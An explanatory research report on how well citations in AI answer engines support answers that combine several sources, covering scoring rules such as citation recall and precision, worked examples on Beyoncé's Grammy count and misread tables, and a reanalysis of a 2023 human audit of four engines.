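# Citation support in AI answer engines when an answer combines several sources

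## Answer engines, citations and what it means for a statement to be supported

An answer engine searches for documents in response to a question, writes a reply in prose, and attaches citations that should let a reader check it. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Answer engines are also called "generative search engines". Sielinski (2026) uses the two names interchangeably in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, and points out that an engine can return different sources when asked the same question twice.

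Some questions, such as "Who won Euro 2024?", need only one passage, since any report of the final gives the answer. "How many Grammys does Beyoncé have without Destiny's Child?" is harder to source, because an engine has to separate her awards from those of her former group. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, took this question from a collection of past Google searches and identified it as one that no single cell of a Wikipedia table answers. An engine might find her career total on one page and the group's share on another, subtract, and cite both pages so that a reader can check the subtraction. This report is about whether citations support answers that combine sources as well as they support answers drawn from one source, how large any shortfall is, and what causes it. All of this depends on what it means for a citation to support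 a statement.

### From question to cited answer

According to Google's developer guide, Gemini first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more search queries, processes the results, and returns a reply with annotations. Each annotation links a stretch of the reply, marked by its starting and ending character, to one web address. The guide uses the football question as its example. In the sample reply, the sentence "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final" links to Al Jazeera, and a following sentence about Spain's record number of titles links to UEFA, the tournament's organiser. Each sentence has one source, which is close to the simplest case for citation.

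OpenAI's guide describes much the same process. The company's reasoning models can also open a page and search within it, and the guide recommends them for questions that need several sources. Developers can request the full list of URLs that the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites.

The difference between the two lists can be large. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the search traffic behind more than 4,000 ChatGPT answers. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the service ran an average of 1.45 queries per answer, retrieved about 23 main candidate pages and cited 6.5. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before replying, it ran nearly 12 queries, retrieved about 74 candidates and cited 7.8. The comparison is rough because the two models did not answer the same questions, but most of the extra pages retrieved seem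 to have gone uncited. GPT-5.4 Thinking searched in more than one round in 87.6% of its runs on questions that required synthesis, against 10.8% on factual lookups. Jiang and colleagues did not establish that the additional rounds led to better sources.

An answer engine can cite only pages it has retrieved, but its language model can also write from what it learned in training, so an answer can include statements that its sources don't support. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put commercial questions to ChatGPT through its API and found that every page it cited came from its own search results. They also found that 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page.

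Systems also differ in when they attach citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve before writing, as Gemini does, according to Google. Another 18% write first and look for sources afterwards, and 4% search while writing. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents. Only 64% of the studies let a single claim carry several citations. A system limited to one citation per claim cannot fully support a sentence that depends on two pages.

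### Verifiability and truth

Liu and colleagues borrow the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose editors must provide sources that fully support what they write. For an answer engine, verifiability is the degree to which a reader can check an answer's statements against its citations. An answer can be true without being verifiable, and vice versa.

An answer engine can give a correct answer but cite a page that doesn't support it, for example by replying that Spain won Euro 2024 and linking to a page about the stadium. This appears to be common. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, covers a test of the summaries that Google places above its search results. The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches on questions with known answers. In February 2026 the summaries were correct 91% of the time, but 56% of the correct ones linked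 to websites that did not completely support them. Oumi itself reports that only 39% of the summaries were both correct and fully supported.

That last figure is probably somewhat harsh. Oumi failed a summary if any claim in it lacked support, even an extra fact that nobody had asked about, and it checked claims only against the text fragment each link pointed to, not the rest of the page. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. The judge was an AI model, which Oumi checked by hand on a small sample, and a Google spokesperson objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Still, these questions had short factual answers, so much citation failure seems to have causes other than combining sources. A low score on combined answers therefore means little without a score on simple ones for comparison.

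An answer can be verifiable without being true. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google ranked him first among technology journalists who eat hot dogs competitively, based on that win. Anyone who checked the answer against the blog post would have found that they agreed.

### The "according to" test

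To judge support, researchers need a rule that doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. The usual rule is Attributable to Identified Sources, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the set of passages that the system offers for it, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

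A statement has to make sense on its own before it can be checked against a source. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until someone works out from the conversation that it means George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues then test this fuller version against a paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph does not mention his age at the time, but the statement passes because a reader can calculate it from the two dates.

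*P* is a set, so several passages may support a statement together, and the hearer may do arithmetic on them. Another of their examples gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the question is whether it follows that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must already know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case because background knowledge varies from person to person. They told their annotators to be strict and to reject a statement that changed even slight details of its source. They also had five people judge each example. They leave the source's reliability to other measures, so the statement about Germain's championship would count as supported.

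### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues based two scores on this test. They treat each sentence of an answer as a statement and exclude the few that need no source, such as a question back to the user or a remark by the system about itself. They keep every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one like "The Pope is Catholic". Citation recall is the share of the remaining statements that their citations, taken together, fully support.

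Recall alone would reward an engine for attaching every page on the web to every sentence. Citation precision guards against that by asking how many of the citations help. An annotator marks each citation as giving full, partial or no support to its statement. With *N* citations in the answer,

citation precision = (*T*<sub>fs</sub> + *T*<sub>ps</sub>) / *N*

Here *T*<sub>fs</sub> is the number of citations that give full support. *T*<sub>ps</sub> is the number that give partial support and meet two further conditions: the statement's citations support it fully when taken together, and none of them does so alone. The harmonic mean of the two scores, known as F<sub>1</sub>, is

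F<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it is high only when both scores are. (Judged this way, the four public engines in the 2023 audit averaged 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision.)

The rule about partial support is meant for statements that combine information from several sources. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels." One cited page mentions only the cardiovascular benefit, and another mentions only the cholesterol benefit. Together the two pages support the whole sentence, so both citations count and the engine is not penalized for using two pages.

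This is distributed support, in which each source holds only part of what the statement asserts and the reader needs all of them. Had one page given both benefits, the sentence would have had single-source support. Had two pages each given both, the support would have been redundant, and a reader could ignore either page without loss. On the screen, distributed and redundant support look the same: a sentence with two links after it. The way to tell them apart is to take one link away and see whether the sentence still stands. Applying Liu and colleagues' rule to variations on the cycling sentence gives these scores:

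| Pages cited for the cycling sentence | Kind of support | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page with both benefits | Single-source | 1 | 1/1 |
| Two pages, each with both benefits | Redundant | 1 | 2/2 |
| A heart page and a cholesterol page | Distributed | 1 | 2/2 |
| The heart page only | Incomplete | 0 | 0/1 |
| The heart page, the cholesterol page and a page with both | Mixed | 1 | 1/3 |

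The bottom two rows show the effect of removing or adding a cited page. Removing one of two necessary pages takes both scores from perfect to zero, even though half of the sentence still has a good source. Adding a page that covers everything cuts precision to a third, because the two partial pages stop counting once another page supports the sentence alone. F<sub>1</sub> falls to 0.5, even though the answer has become easier to check.

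The choice to judge support sentence by sentence also matters. If the cycling sentence were split in two, each half would have a single source. Splitting would not help with the Beyoncé subtraction, because the figure depends on both pages. Liu and colleagues recognise that sentences often contain several claims, but they kept to whole sentences because there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim.

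### Entailment models

Human judging of this kind is slow. Liu and colleagues asked each of four engines 1,450 questions and used 34 annotators, who took about four minutes for each answer with citations. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) describe human evaluation as expensive and difficult to reproduce. They instead use an entailment model, a language model that predicts whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise).

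The ALCE benchmark joins all the passages that a sentence cites into one text, which serves as the premise, and uses the sentence as the hypothesis. The model returns 1 if the sentence follows from the premise and 0 if it does not, and the average over an answer's sentences is its citation recall. Because the passages are joined, the model can detect distributed support, as when it receives the heart page and the cholesterol page together. ALCE uses a separate rule for precision that involves removing citations one at a time.

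Schreieder and colleagues found that most measurement of attribution now relies on entailment models, and that studies with human judges often devise their own criteria, which makes their results hard to compare. The models' verdicts agree fairly well with people's. Gao and colleagues' automatic scores matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. These figures are averages over sentences with one citation and sentences with several.

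The models are weakest at detecting partial support. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024) compared seven automatic measures with human judgments. The best entailment-based measures distinguished full support from no support well, but struggled to identify partial support. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot detect partial support and that this makes their precision scores lower than human ones. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* (2024) used human judges for the same reason. The judges ranked the systems in much the same order as the automatic scores did, but often scored them somewhat higher. When support is distributed across sources, each citation supports only part of the statement, so this weakness mainly affects answers that combine sources. It may have little effect on how systems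 rank but still distort comparisons between simple and combined answers.

### Three explanations for a low score

If an engine's answer to the Beyoncé question scores badly, one possible reason is that the search never found a page with the group's share of the awards. In their audit, Liu and colleagues similarly suspected that when no retrieved page answers the question directly, the engine writes sentences that its citations do not support.

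Another possibility is that the engine had both pages but subtracted wrongly, or cited only the page with the career total. The Miami Herald article describes a case in which Google found the right page but still answered wrongly. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own list of 165 inductees, which includes Ma, but replied that there was no record of his induction.

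The engine may also have made no mistake. It could have found both pages, done the sum and cited the pages correctly, while the answer lost marks under the scoring rule because neither page alone supports the figure.

These explanations make different predictions. If search causes the gap between simple and combined answers, giving the model the right documents should close most of it. If a gap remains, the cause is probably the writing and citing, or the scoring. People could help separate those two by reading all the cited pages together and judging the same answers again. More than one explanation can also hold at once, and a study that looks only at finished answers from a public engine will measure their combined effect.

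## Why a combined answer asks more of its citations

An answer engine can score worse on answers that combine facts even if it finds and cites each fact equally well, however many a question needs. Part of the shortfall is a matter of probability, because several facts are marked as a single statement. The rest comes from claims that appear in none of the sources, such as the difference between two figures, and from facts that lose their meaning out of context. These effects respond differently to changes in the scoring, so it helps to work out their size and shape before looking at any measurements.

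### Several facts in one sentence

If a sentence has *k* parts, and the cited pages support each part with probability *p*, independently of the others, then they support the whole sentence with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. An engine whose citations support 90% of individual parts would therefore fully support about 73% of its three-part sentences and 59% of its five-part sentences.

Assuming independence probably makes the pass rate too low. When five facts come from one page, a link to that page supports all five, and a link to the wrong page may support none. Questions also vary in difficulty. An engine might source every fact on easy questions and 80% of facts on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, its average is still 0.9, but the pass rate for five-part sentences rises from 0.59 to 0.66.

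A crude way to model such correlation is to assume that with probability *c* all the parts share one outcome, and that otherwise they are independent:

P(full support) = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two parts. If *c* = 1, a long sentence does as well as a short one.

Whatever the correlation, the chance that a sentence is fully supported is at most *p*, because a sentence can't be fully supported more often than any one of its parts. The chance that at least one part fails is no more than the sum of the parts' separate chances of failure, so the chance of full support is at least 1 − *k*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative. It would equal this minimum if no two parts ever failed together. Something close to this could happen if an engine had room for only a few links per sentence, so that citing a source for one fact meant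 leaving out the source for another.

| Parts in the sentence | Floor | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

If each part is scored separately, the drop disappears. The expected share of supported parts is *p* for any number of parts and any correlation, so every figure in the table would be 0.90. Layout alone can therefore change a score. With the same facts and links, a list of five health benefits has perhaps a 59% chance of full support when scored as one sentence, but averages 90% support when split into five bullet points.

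The drop matters to a reader who needs all five facts to be right, but it is weak evidence that an engine combines sources badly, because an engine without that weakness would show it too. Marking the parts separately has the drawback that someone must decide which link belongs to which part. Liu and colleagues point out that a link placed after two claims could be meant for both or only for the second.

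### A figure that no page gives

Answering "How many Grammys does Beyoncé have without Destiny's Child?" takes a derived claim, one that a reader has to work out from what the sources contain. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, gives the main facts on one page. According to *Beyoncé Knowles*, she had 35 wins as of the 2025 ceremony and won her first three with Destiny's Child, which leaves 32. A derived claim doesn't always need several sources, and one link may be enough for this one.

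The number 32 also appears on that page, but there it is her career total after the 2023 ceremony, including group awards. An engine that copied it would give the right answer by accident. A reader who searched the page for "32" would find it and might well be satisfied, although the passage concerns a different quantity.

The Academy's page for the group, *Destiny's Child*, lists two wins instead of three, which would make the answer 33. The discrepancy comes from the song "Say My Name", which won two awards in 2001. The group received the award for best performance by a duo or group. The Academy's page for *LaShawn Daniels*, one of the song's writers, shows that the award for Best R&B Song went to seven named songwriters, including Beyoncé. Her total of 35 includes that songwriting award but the group's total of two doesn't, so 35 − 2 mixes two ways of counting. The engine has to choose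 whether to count the songwriting award as a Destiny's Child win, because none of the pages specifies this.

The statement that Beyoncé's first three wins came with the group also doesn't rule out a fourth with the group later, and the group did receive more nominations in 2005 and 2006. The long table on her page doesn't help, because it lists awards and nominations together without marking which ones she won, so counting its rows would only count nominations. The group's total of two wins does rule out a later one, since the performance awards for "Say My Name" and "Survivor" already account for both.

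An error in one source can make a combined answer wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. NBC New York's *How Many Grammys Does Beyoncé Have?* (2022) credits Destiny's Child with the 2004 award for "The Closer I Get to You", a duet between Beyoncé and Luther Vandross, which brings the group's wins to four. An engine that subtracted those four from the Academy's career total would get 31. That answer would be wrong, although it would follow "according to" the two pages.

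| What the answer needs | Can a citation carry it? |
|---|---|
| 35 wins as of 2025 | Yes: *Beyoncé Knowles* gives the figure |
| Three early wins with the group | Yes: the same page |
| No later wins with the group | Indirectly, through the total on *Destiny’s Child* |
| Counting the songwriting award as a group win | Sources can show who received it, but the choice remains |
| Counting awards shared with Jay-Z and others as hers | No: it depends on what the user meant |
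| 35 − 3 = 32 | No, but any reader can check it |

Citations can therefore support the inputs, and a reader can redo the arithmetic. The choices about what counts are harder to check, because an answer of "32" with two links doesn't show them. The answer "She has 35, of which three came with Destiny's Child, so 32 without the group" is longer but leaves the reader much less to work out.

### When a list has to be complete

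If ten pages each name one winner of a prize, they support ten separate claims that someone won, but not the claim "these are the ten winners", because an eleventh winner wouldn't contradict any of the pages. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys the same problem in large databases of facts such as Wikidata, which may list winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics without indicating whether the list is complete.

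Database researchers distinguish between the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from a database as false, and the open-world assumption, which treats it as unknown. If a database records only Marie Curie's Polish citizenship, the answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world one. The closed-world assumption is reasonable when the data is complete. Companies usually have a full list of their employees, and major sports leagues have one of their members, but a handful of retrieved webpages is rarely complete.

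A statement that uses "only", "none", "most" or "the largest", or that gives a total, can be wrong if relevant information is missing. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a search for the astronomer who discovered the most planets. If Geoffrey Marcy is absent from the database, the search may return the wrong person even if every fact it uses is correct.

Another relevant page usually adds support for an ordinary statement or leaves its support unchanged. But when the claim is that a list is complete, such as "these are the ten winners", another page that names one of the ten adds almost no support, while a page that names an eleventh refutes the claim. Agreement between pages does provide some evidence. Statisticians can estimate the size of a set from the overlap between random samples of it, and Razniewski and colleagues describe methods of this kind. But webpages often copy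 one another, so ten pages with the same ten names may amount to one sample. In any case, an estimate that a list is probably complete is weaker support than a source from which its completeness follows.

A stated total can show that a list is complete. If one source says that 218 people have won the physics prize, and a list contains 218 different people who each won it, the list must be complete. The total and the list have to use the same definition and the same date. A count of prizes would not match a list of people if anyone had won twice, and a count from last year may already be out of date. The names also have to be right, since a list with one wrong name and one omission would still have 218 names. A claim about most winners doesn't require a full list. If the total is 218, finding 110 winners who hold a doctorate is enough to support the claim that most of them do, even if nobody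 has checked the other 108.

Some sets have no definite number of members. Playing the violin was one of Albert Einstein's hobbies, but Razniewski and colleagues note that it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count. For sets like this, an engine can avoid the problem by not presenting its list as complete. The sentence about cycling from Liu and colleagues' audit begins "Health benefits of cycling include", so two pages that name one benefit each are enough to support it. They would not be enough if it began "The health benefits of cycling are", because that wording implies a complete list.

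### What a table cell means

A table cell that contains "8" supports no claim until the reader knows its row, column, unit and usually its date. Rashkin and colleagues' annotator guidelines include several captions that a language model got wrong because it kept the number but lost some of this context.

A table about the 1825 election for Costa Rica's head of state gives numbers for each candidate by place, but no unit. A caption described the numbers as seats. Nothing in the table or its heading identifies them as seats, so the caption is unsupported under the guidelines, even though the numbers match.

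A caption for a table of the baseball player Manny Trillo's career statistics matched numbers to the wrong columns. It gave him 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases, but in the table 1,780 is the number of games he played and 1,562 is the number of hits. A caption about the 1877 New York state election compared the votes of candidates in the same row, who shared a party ticket but were running for different offices, and declared one of them the winner. Compared with his actual opponents, who are listed in the same column as him, he seems to have lost.

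One example that the guidelines accept shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. The caption names Albanians as the largest ethnic group in the Kosovan town of Gjilan, "followed by Serbs with 624 and Roma with 361 persons". According to the guidelines, a reader can easily work out from the table that Albanians are the largest group, which is true. But the caption omits the year of its figures, 2011, and the table's row for 1998 has 19,481 Serbs. A ranking also requires a complete set of groups, which the table's columns don't provide. The text above the table lists 978 Turks, who have no column and would outnumber the Serbs, although the same text puts the Serbs second.

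An answer engine that retrieves pages in fragments may also get the middle of a long table without its headings. Combining cells from two tables requires more context, because the engine needs the row, column, unit and date of each cell, and the units, dates and definitions also have to match.

### Does an unstated inference count as support?

Whether its sources support "32" depends partly on whose rules apply. Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, editors may not combine facts from different sources, or from two passages of the same source, to reach or imply a conclusion unless a reliable source has already made the same argument. Under the policy, a source "directly supports" a statement only if it explicitly contains the information.

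The policy illustrates the danger with two sentences about the United Nations. Both start with the UN's aim of maintaining international peace and security. One continues "but since its creation there have been 160 wars", which implies that the UN has failed. The other continues "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars", which implies the opposite. Both sentences use the same two facts, and an editor could find good sources for each.

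Routine calculations are an exception. Editors may add numbers, convert units or work out a person's age, provided they agree that the result is correct and a meaningful reflection of the sources. They may also take information from a table or chart if the reading is straightforward. The policy warns against comparing statistics from sources that used different methods.

The "according to" test that Rashkin and colleagues devised is, as written, more permissive than Wikipedia's rules. The two give the same result for George Harrison's age, which takes only a routine calculation, and could do so for Beyoncé if the total and the number subtracted were counted the same way. They differ on verbal inferences. Suppose one page gives a writer's birthplace as Bonn, and another places Bonn in North Rhine-Westphalia. It follows that the writer was born in North Rhine-Westphalia, so that claim should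 pass the "according to" test. Wikipedia's wording forbids it unless a source has made the connection, though probably few editors would object.

In practice the gap is narrower, because the annotators were told to assume nothing beyond the text, fail anything misleadingly worded, and consider whether the source's author would agree with the interpretation. They also judged each summary as a whole, because two passages can each be faithful to a source but give a false impression when joined. An annotator following these instructions might well reject both UN sentences, while an entailment model would be more likely to accept them, since "but" and "only" barely change the facts that would make either sentence true.

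The strongest argument for Wikipedia's rule is that an inference contains a judgment for which no source is responsible. Readers who see links after a conclusion tend to assume that the publishers reached it, so if the conclusion is the writer's own, the links give it unearned authority. It is also harder to check than a simple fact, because the reader has to find every premise and then decide whether they are enough to support it. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a language model as to a volunteer editor, whose mistakes other editors can dispute on a talk page.

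On the other hand, people ask answer engines questions that nobody has answered in print. An encyclopedia can leave out a fact that no source gives, but an engine that did the same would have to give its user two numbers to subtract. Valid reasoning also adds nothing that the premises don't already contain. Someone who accepts that she has 35 awards and won exactly three with the group cannot sensibly reject 32 as the number she won without it. Requiring a page that states that number could lead the engine to a worse source, or to the passage about 2023.

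When judging citations, it seems reasonable to accept an inference if any reader could repeat it from the cited pages, and to reject it if it depends on what the facts mean or which of them matter. Under this rule, the subtraction and the birthplace pass, and the UN sentences fail. Wikipedia also lets editors show their working in a footnote, which would suit an answer engine too. Evaluators who use a different rule will score the same answers differently, mostly those with derived claims.

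### What the data should show

If probability alone explains the shortfall, combined answers should score worse than simple ones when evaluators mark whole sentences, but about the same when they mark each fact separately. If 90% of single-fact statements have full support, then between 70% and 90% of three-fact statements should have it. A figure of 60% would mean that individual facts have worse support when combined, and the next step would be to examine the search or the writing. For sentences with the same number of facts, the drop should be smaller when the facts come from one page than when they come from several.

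Derived claims will probably still be at a disadvantage when annotators mark each item separately, because a subtraction can't be split into smaller items. An experiment could directly measure how much of this disadvantage comes from the scoring rule. Two groups of annotators would read the same answers and the same pages. The first group would be told to accept simple calculations, and the second to require an explicit statement. Any disadvantage that remained in the first group's scores would have to come from the engine or its search.

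Completeness claims are harder to check because marking a list item by item can miss them. In a list of ten winners, every name can pass while nobody marks the implied claim that there are only ten. Even if lists scored as well as paragraphs, that wouldn't show that the citations support completeness unless the evaluators had marked that claim separately. If they had, giving the engine one page with the total should raise the score a lot, while more pages about individual winners should make little difference.

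Errors from misread tables should also persist under item-by-item marking, since the error in Manny Trillo's 1,780 "hits" lies within a single item. But they should become rarer if the model receives each number with its heading, unit and date, or if someone first rewrites the table as sentences. If they stay as common, lost context was not the main cause.

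## Human audits of public answer engines

Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit is still the best human evidence on how well citations support answers drawn from lists and tables. For nearly half of the questions, they knew whether Wikipedia gives the answer in a paragraph, a list or a table. Citations supported fewer statements when the answer was in a list or table, and fewest when no single table cell answered the question. Newer audits cover many more answers, but none seems to have compared results by these answer types.

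### Sorting questions by their answers

These questions come from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real Google searches paired with answers from Wikipedia. The long answer is the passage that contains the information, which may be a paragraph, a list or a table. The short answer is a name, number or phrase within that passage that answers the question. Some searches have only a long answer. Explaining where the "knock on wood" superstition came from, for example, takes most of a paragraph.

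| Long answer | Search with a short answer | Search without one |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | what is the queen of spain's name | where did knock on wood superstition come from |
| List | what is the most nominated film for the oscars | is all of florida in the same time zone |
| Table | how many episodes are there in quantum leap | michael jordan career high against every nba team |

Liu and colleagues took 100 searches from each of these six groups and another 100 for which the dataset has no answer. They point out that table questions without a short answer often require an engine to combine several cells or pages, as the Beyoncé question does. The other groups are more mixed. The question about the most nominated film has a short answer, but it is correct only if nobody overlooked a film with more nominations. One good page about time zones would answer the Florida question, even though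 it has no short answer.

### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues collected answers from the four engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) in February and March 2023. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not yet include citations in their answers. Besides the 700 NaturalQuestions searches, they gave each engine 750 other questions, many of them more open-ended. These included questions from the entrance exam for Oxford's All Souls College and the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, debate topics generated by a language model, and searches based on wikiHow titles. The researchers submitted some of the Reddit questions as soon as users posted them, so that the engines could not copy replies from the thread.

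The 34 annotators worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had to pass a qualifying test. They first read each answer without its citations and rated how fluent and helpful it seemed. They then opened the cited pages and judged whether they supported each statement. If a statement had several citations, they read all of its cited pages together.

Most answers had only one annotator, but three people judged each answer in a sample of 250. Pairs of them agreed 82.2% of the time on whether a statement's citations fully supported it. That figure includes agreement by chance, so the judgments were fairly noisy. Random errors would tend to obscure differences between groups of questions rather than create them.

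The overall averages of 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision conceal large differences between the engines:

| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 |

NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions, while the other engines answered nearly all of them. Declining might have left NeevaAI with an easier set of questions, although Liu and colleagues did not find that abstaining led to better scores.

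### Recall falls most on tables

Across the six groups, average recall is lower for lists and tables than for paragraphs, and lower still when there is no short answer.

| Long answer | Recall with a short answer (%) | Recall without one (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 65.9 | 59.7 | 6.2 |
| List | 63.5 | 53.9 | 9.6 |
| Table | 60.8 | 47.1 | 13.7 |

Paragraph questions lose 6.2 points even though a single Wikipedia passage contains everything the engine needs, so some of the loss is unrelated to combining sources. If 6.2 points is a fair estimate of that part, list questions lose an extra 3.4 points and table questions an extra 7.5.

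Precision behaves differently:

| Long answer | Precision with a short answer (%) | Precision without one (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 81.5 | 78.7 | 2.8 |
| List | 76.4 | 74.5 | 1.9 |
| Table | 74.2 | 71.1 | 3.1 |

List and table questions score four to eight points below paragraph questions, but lacking a short answer lowers scores by about the same amount for all three. So when a table question has no short answer, the main change is that more statements lack adequate support, while the citations the engine does attach are only slightly worse.

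Recall for table questions without a short answer was 47.1%, below the 53.4% for searches with no Wikipedia answer in the dataset and close to the 44.3% for the All Souls exam, which asks questions such as "Should wealth be inheritable?" But the annotators, who gave their ratings before they saw the citations, found these table answers about as helpful as the rest, at 4.49 out of 5 against an average of 4.50. They rated the answers lower for fluency, at 4.36 against 4.48 overall, and Liu and colleagues describe many of them as stilted collections of facts from different sources.

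### What changes without YouChat

YouChat often gave no citations at all, so its scores reveal little about how an engine cites a list or a table. The averages for the other three engines are higher, and the pattern changes somewhat:

| Long answer | Recall with a short answer (%) | Recall without one (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 77.3 | 72.3 | 5.0 |
| List | 77.5 | 66.4 | 11.1 |
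| Table | 70.9 | 58.9 | 12.0 |

Lists with a short answer now do as well as paragraphs, which suggests that the list format does little harm if one item answers the question. Without a short answer, lists do much worse than paragraphs. Tables trail paragraphs by 6.4 points with a short answer and 13.4 without one. Engines can misread a single table cell, which could explain the smaller gap, but the larger gap probably has other causes as well.

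When there was no short answer, all four engines lost more recall on tables than on paragraphs, by about four to nine points. NeevaAI lost 4.4 points on tables and 0.2 on paragraphs, Bing Chat 14.3 and 5.8, Perplexity 17.2 and 9.0, and YouChat 19.1 and 9.8. Results for lists were less consistent, because YouChat lost only 5.0 points on them, about half its loss on paragraphs.

Bing Chat's precision on table questions without a short answer was 92.5%, higher than on table questions with one (89.0%) and nearly its best for any question group. But its recall on the same questions was 49.2%, the lowest of its twelve groups.

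Both figures can be true because Bing Chat's main failing on these questions was leaving statements uncited, not citing several pages badly. Out of 100 statements, about 49 had full support. If each of those had one or two useful citations, there were between 49 and 98 useful citations. At 92.5% precision, that leaves four to eight useless ones. Even if each of these was attached to a different unsupported statement, more than 40 of the 51 unsupported statements must have had no citation. The estimate is rough because it treats averages as if they came from one long answer, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

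The same calculation for NeevaAI and Perplexity shows that two engines with similar recall can need different fixes. NeevaAI had 65.1% recall and 64.2% precision on these questions, so there were enough useless citations for every unsupported statement to have had one. Perplexity had 62.4% recall and 71.7% precision, so there were enough useless citations for well over half of its unsupported statements to have had one.

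### Retrieval and copying

Liu and colleagues suspect that recall is lower when no retrieved page answers the question directly. This fits the low scores on the All Souls questions, which have no ready-made answers online, and the uncited statements in Bing Chat's answers about tables.

The researchers attribute higher citation precision to engines copying from the pages they cite. For every citation that gave full or partial support, annotators pasted in the fewest sentences from the page that justified their judgment. The researchers then measured how closely each statement resembled those sentences, using BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. Bing Chat copied most closely, with a BLEU score of 44.1 out of 100, and had the highest precision. Across the four engines, the correlation between similarity and precision was 0.80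 for both measures.

Copying can produce well-cited statements that don't answer the question. One All Souls question was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. In general, engines with higher precision seemed less helpful to annotators, with a correlation of −0.96.

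If this explanation is right, combined answers are at a disadvantage because no page states the combined answer for an engine to copy. The engine could copy a sentence about Beyoncé's career total and another about Destiny's Child, but it would have to write the result of the subtraction itself.

The evidence for a link between copying and precision is weaker than the correlation of 0.80 suggests, because it comes from only four engines and Bing Chat accounts for most of the correlation. Among the other three, the correlation is slightly negative, with Perplexity copying the least and having the highest precision. A better test would compare copied and rewritten statements from the same engine, which would remove the differences between products.

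The annotators judged all of a statement's citations together, so an engine did not lose recall for spreading its support over several pages. This makes the scoring rule a less likely cause of a low score. The other two possible causes are poor searching and poor writing. The audit can't separate them because Liu and colleagues saw only the finished answers, not the pages that each engine had retrieved.

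Marking whole sentences could also have contributed to the gap. If sentences about tables contain twice as many facts as sentences about paragraphs, and each fact is supported or unsupported independently, recall on tables should be the square of recall on paragraphs. Recall was 77.3% for paragraphs with a short answer, which squared is 59.8%, and 58.9% for tables without a short answer. The match may well be a coincidence, since the audit did not count facts per sentence, but the calculation shows that even a gap this large does not prove that the engines handled individual facts worse.

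### How reliable is the difference?

The form of an answer on Wikipedia is only a rough guide to how many sources an engine needs. One Wikipedia table might list Michael Jordan's highest score against every team, so one citation would be enough. When Wikipedia gives a short answer in a paragraph, an engine may cite three news sites that all repeat it. The groups also differ in topic, since sports records and television episodes tend to appear in tables.

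Each group contains only 100 searches, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for them. As a rough estimate, if recall varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 40 points, one engine's average for a group has a standard error of 40/√100 = 4 points. The average over four engines then has a standard error between 2 points, if each engine fails on different questions, and 4 points, if all four fail on the same ones.

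| Comparison | Difference in points | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Tables with and without a short answer | 13.7 | ±6 to ±11 |
| Extra loss on tables compared with paragraphs | 7.5 | ±8 to ±16 |
| Extra loss on lists compared with paragraphs | 3.4 | ±8 to ±16 |

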